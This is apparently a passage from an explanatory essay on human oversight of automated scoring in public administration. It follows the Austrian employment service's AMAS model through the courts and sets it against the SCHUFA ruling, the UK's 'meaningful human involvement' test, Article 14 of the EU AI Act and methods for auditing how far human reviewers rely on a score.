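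In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the model from the start of 2021 unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. It argued that a public body needed a specific law for this kind of profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. It also thought the AMS would be making automated decisions. The guidelines gave advisers the final say, but they were internal instructions that nobody outside the AMS could enforce, and some advisers might simply adopt the score.

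The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. It held that European law restricted only decisions made without any human intervention. The authority had warned that shorter interviews would lead advisers to accept the score routinely. The court replied that whether the AMS prevented misuse was separate from whether the processing was lawful. On that view, a clear instruction to think independently was enough to keep the model outside the rule on automated decisions, whatever advisers later did.

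### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to be spared decisions that rest solely on a computer's processing of their data, for example on a profile of them, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

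On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a system can fall under the rule on "solely" automated decisions even when a person makes the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that somebody will repay a loan and passes the figure to banks. The bank decides whether to lend, but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The EU court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it.

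The judges worried that there would be a gap in people's protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. A rejected applicant could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, so the person affected does not have to invoke it. A law that permits automated decisions must at least let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

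This argument does not fully apply to an employment service. The AMS both calculated the score and chose the support, so a job seeker would have had only one body to ask, and it had the information. But the judges were also concerned that organisations could evade the rule by dividing a decision into steps. A public agency can do that as easily as a bank, by having someone at the end accept whatever the program proposes.

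### The Austrian courts after SCHUFA

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks later. It agreed with the AMS that existing law described the service's tasks and data clearly enough to permit the processing in general. But it annulled the lower court's decision because the score could count as an automated decision even though advisers made the final one. Training and instructions might show that advisers used more than the score, but they did not rule out that the score was decisive.

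The lower court had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it. If the score was decisive, the AMS would need a law that allowed this kind of decision and protected the people affected. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof saw no such provision in the statute governing the AMS and sent the case back.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. PPC Land reports that the court found an adviser always interviewed the job seeker before assessing their chances, and had the power to change the result. The program could not overwrite a correction. Advisers could read an explanation of each classification, and a designated colleague in every office checked results that looked wrong. Managers could track corrections and step in if an adviser routinely accepted scores. The court called the advisers' involvement "not merely formal, but rather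 substantive in nature". It did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one (Eurofound, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR*, 2025).

Eurofound, an EU agency, interpreted the ruling as supporting the model's continued use, but the AMS had already abandoned it. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, AMS head Johannes Kopf says that the ban had forced the AMS to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million. He did not intend to revive AMAS.

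The ruling is good evidence that the AMS designed its safeguards with some care, but much weaker evidence of how advisers would have behaved. The court saw no sign that they would treat the score as decisive, but the AMS had never made the model compulsory. A pilot had begun in late 2018, and its records might have shown how often advisers changed the assigned group, and for which job-seekers. If Kopf is right about the deletion, those records are probably gone, though PPC Land reports that a voluntary pilot continued after the ban, which is hard to reconcile with his account. Polish clerks could also change a profile, but they seldom did.

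### How an official's habits change the law

Two Austrian job centres could use the same model and guidelines but give advisers different amounts of time. Advisers at one might have 45 minutes for each client and often choose a different group, while advisers at the other have ten minutes and nearly always accept the score. On the reasoning in SCHUFA, the second office may be making automated decisions while the first is not. The first could end up in the same position within a single winter if unemployment rose and nobody hired more staff.

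The legal duty falls on the agency because it controls the data. An adviser who defers to the score because she has only ten minutes for a case has not herself breached Article 22 of the GDPR. But her managers cannot know which rules apply to the agency until they find out how she uses the score in practice.

This creates a problem for Anna Berg, whose rent-allowance program predicts incomes better than she can. The better her reasons for deferring to the program, the more likely its output is to count as an automated decision. Her office could urge staff to override the program more often, but that would probably produce more mistakes. It would do better to ask the legislature for a law that permits officials to defer to the program and gives applicants the right to reply and to have a person reconsider the decision. Article 22 allows such a law, and although it makes no exception for accurate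 programs, it doesn't forbid officials to benefit from them.

Nobody has settled how strong the reliance must be. The question is easy when a score leads to refusal in nearly every case, but it is much less clear how a court should rule when an adviser listens to a client for half an hour, forms a tentative view, and lets the score decide between two groups.

### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

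The adviser who listened for half an hour would probably pass this test, because she considered the case and could have decided differently. Under SCHUFA, the same decision might still count as automated if the score ultimately determined it. The British test is therefore easier for a conscientious official to meet, though Green complained that such policies seldom define "meaningful".

Failing to show meaningful human involvement also has fewer consequences under British law, which now generally permits fully automated decisions with significant effects, provided that the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The law remains stricter about sensitive data such as health records. AMAS used data on health impairments, so a British agency with a similar model would have to show either meaningful involvement or one of a few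 narrow grounds for doing without it.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Whether Article 22 applies depends on how a decision was made. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates how developers build a system and how agencies use it. Article 14 of the act sets out requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services.

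Ms Novak, an invented client, is a 54-year-old bookkeeper with a bad back who lives in a district with few jobs. The model puts her in the low group. In the interview, her adviser, Mr Gruber, learns that she has finished two-thirds of a payroll qualification and that a local tax firm has offered to hire her once she completes it. The remaining course counts as expensive specialist training.

| Part of Article 14 | What it requires | What it would mean for Mr Gruber |
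|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | Developers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | His screen lets him question and correct a group |
| Paragraph 2 | Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse | The AMS plans for advisers who accept every score |
| Paragraph 3 | Oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its setting. The developer builds it in, specifies measures for the user, or does both | The program protects his corrections, and the office gives him time to make them |
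| Paragraph 4(a) | Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it behaves oddly | He knows that it has no field for a job offer |
| Paragraph 4(b) | They must be able to remain aware of automation bias | His training covers it |
| Paragraph 4(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly | He knows that "low" is a forecast about work, not about what a course would achieve |
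| Paragraph 4(d) | They must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system at all | He can move Ms Novak to the middle group |
| Paragraph 4(e) | They must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it | Someone in the service can switch the model off |
| Paragraph 5 | Two competent people must separately confirm a match by remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities | Nothing, since the model does not identify people from their bodies |

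Most of this describes what an overseer must be able to do. A developer could satisfy paragraph 4 with a clear manual and a working override button even if advisers never used either. Paragraph 4(b) requires especially little, because someone who understands automation bias can still be subject to it.

Separate articles deal with the agencies that use a high-risk system. Such an agency must:

- follow the developer's instructions
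- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and report the matter if it appears to create a serious risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them

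A public body must also register its use of the system and assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe the planned human oversight. An agency that develops its own model, as the AMS did, would also have the developer's duties.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the first group of systems, which includes those used for public benefits, and from August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery. Until the duties take effect, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main European rule for an agency with a score like the Austrian one.

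Whether the act would have covered AMAS is debatable. Kopf said that today one would probably use AI instead of the regression calculations used then, which suggests that he did not regard the model as AI. But the act's definition is broad and depends on whether a system infers from its inputs how to produce predictions or recommendations. If the act did apply, and support for job seekers counted as an essential public service, the model would be high-risk even though advisers made the final decision, because a system in one of the listed areas is always high-risk if it profiles people.

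### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

None of these laws explains when a person with an override button will use it well. The philosopher Sarah Sterz and her co-authors argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions, summarised in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). She needs causal power, meaning the means to intervene, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it. She also needs self-control, which means being in charge of what she does and not exhausted or drunk. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning the motivation to do the job properly.

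Mr Gruber has causal power over Ms Novak's classification because he can change her group and the program cannot change it back. The Arkansas nurses had no such power over a patient's hours. He has much less power over the model. If he thinks it underrates everyone with a bad back, he can ask the designated colleague to check a result, but he cannot alter the calculation. Even in the middle group, Ms Novak is not guaranteed a course if the money has run out.

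He is also well placed to notice when the model has missed something about an individual. The interview supplied two facts that the model did not have, and the explanation on his screen would help him see this. PPC Land reports that the model recorded education at only three levels, so it would not have recorded an unfinished payroll qualification. But, like the Toeslagen officials, he cannot tell from his own cases whether the model is wrong about a whole group, such as women with care duties.

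Self-control depends heavily on how the agency organises the work. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, which left about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as checking borderline answers or looking for the kinds of mistake the system tended to make. The workshops were small and were meant to help design better screens, not to measure how many errors people caught. Still, an adviser who receives a full day's scores with the instruction to "check them" is in a similar position. The data protection authority worried about shortened interviews for much the same reason.

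It is hard to require suitable intentions by law, but an agency can easily undermine them. If a correction means extra paperwork and a manager's disapproval, Mr Gruber may leave Ms Novak in her current group. The AMS planned the opposite incentive, since its managers were to look out for advisers who never corrected anything. A well-meaning adviser can still work against the service's aims. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* uses the example of employment services to show that even a reviewer who is allowed to change only a small share of recommendations can undo the aims of those who introduced the system. If 100 advisers each move three deserving clients into the middle group, every change may be reasonable, but 300 more people will compete for the same number of courses, and no adviser can see this from their own cases alone.

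All four conditions are necessary, so an agency cannot make up for a lack of time with more training. The conditions are less useful for testing whether a particular reviewer is effective. "Enough knowledge to recognise a risk" is nearly the same as being able to spot the error, so an agency would find out whether Mr Gruber has this knowledge by checking whether he spots errors.

### Who oversees the adviser

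In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which designated people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it for a particular task. They consider it effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, so giving someone authority to intervene is not enough on its own.

Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, she notices wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, she corrects wrong outputs and trusts right ones well enough that she and the system together do better than either alone. The Austrian guidelines relied on advisers to achieve something close to synergy, since the AMS wanted better decisions than either advisers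 or the model would make alone. The court required much less of advisers when it ruled in the AMS's favour.

The framework also separates the task from its oversight. A radiologist who uses a program to read a brain scan is carrying out the task, and a senior colleague who audits her diagnoses is overseeing it. Similarly, Mr Gruber is doing his ordinary job with the help of a score, while the colleague who checks odd results and the manager who tracks corrections provide the oversight. The line is not sharp, because Gaube and colleagues also count a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as an overseer. But it matters for agencies, since if the adviser is part of the task, somebody else has to monitor his habits too.

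They recommend at least three layers. Real-time oversight applies to single outputs, such as when Mr Gruber moves Ms Novak to another group. Systemic oversight involves reviewing many cases together and changing the model, the staffing or the instructions as a result. An analyst might discover that people with half-finished qualifications find work more often than the model predicts, and have it retrained. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In Austria it would include checking whether advisers had come to rely on the score so heavily that Article 22 applied. An agency with only the first layer relies on its advisers to find faults that can be detected only through the other two.

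### Auditing the reviewers

The easiest check is to log how long each review takes. If the explanation of a score takes a minute to read and an adviser confirms 60 classifications in ten minutes, he cannot have read most of the explanations. Review times can reveal cases like this, but they are not enough to identify a good review. Mr Gruber might need only five seconds to change Ms Novak's group after talking to her for half an hour, while a colleague who left the screen open over lunch would have a long review on record. The log should therefore cover the interview as well as the time spent on the screen.

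Override rates are more informative when an agency breaks them down by adviser and by client. Suppose advisers correct 5 per cent of group assignments on average. An adviser who corrects at that rate has a 36 per cent chance of changing none of his first 20, so that record is unremarkable. Changing none of 100 is more notable, because the chance is only 0.6 per cent. Among 1,000 such advisers, though, about six would do so by luck, so a manager should read some of the files before drawing conclusions. She should also avoid setting a minimum rate, because advisers could meet it by changing a few assignments at random, which could put clients in the wrong group.

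Neither check measures how far the score determined a client's group, which is what the Verwaltungsgerichtshof wanted to know. An agency could find out by comparing clients just above and just below a cut-off. Suppose the low group ends at a 25 per cent chance of work. Two hundred clients score just under that figure and another 200 just over it, so their predicted chances are almost the same.

| Share whom advisers placed in the middle group | Just below the cut-off | Just above the cut-off |
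|---|---|---|
| Office A | 10% | 92% |
| Office B | 45% | 52% |

In Office A, a trivial difference in the score nearly always changed the outcome, so the score was decisive for these clients, however long the interviews lasted. In Office B, advisers mostly decided on other grounds. The comparison covers only people near the cut-off, and advisers may have good reasons to agree with the model about someone far below it. It also does not show which office made better decisions. But it would give a court a figure for how much advisers relied on the score, which a training manual cannot provide.

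Audits are most useful when somebody outside the agency acts on them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools for quality, fairness and accuracy. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", and no court could examine them decision by decision. One audit can cover many cases, so the amount of checking need not rise with the number of decisions. The same reasoning applies to the officials who use the tools. An agency that wants a judge to accept its officials' review as genuine could be required to produce the cut-off comparison and the corrections, broken down by group.

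The AMS could not have produced this evidence for nationwide use before the launch, because compulsory use changes how people work. The Austrian courts could only approve or reject a plan, but a legislature could authorise such a score for one year, require the agency to keep the logs and publish the comparison, and let the permission lapse unless the results justify renewing it. Ms Novak would still depend on Mr Gruber for her payroll course during that year, so she would also need a quick way to ask someone else to review her case.
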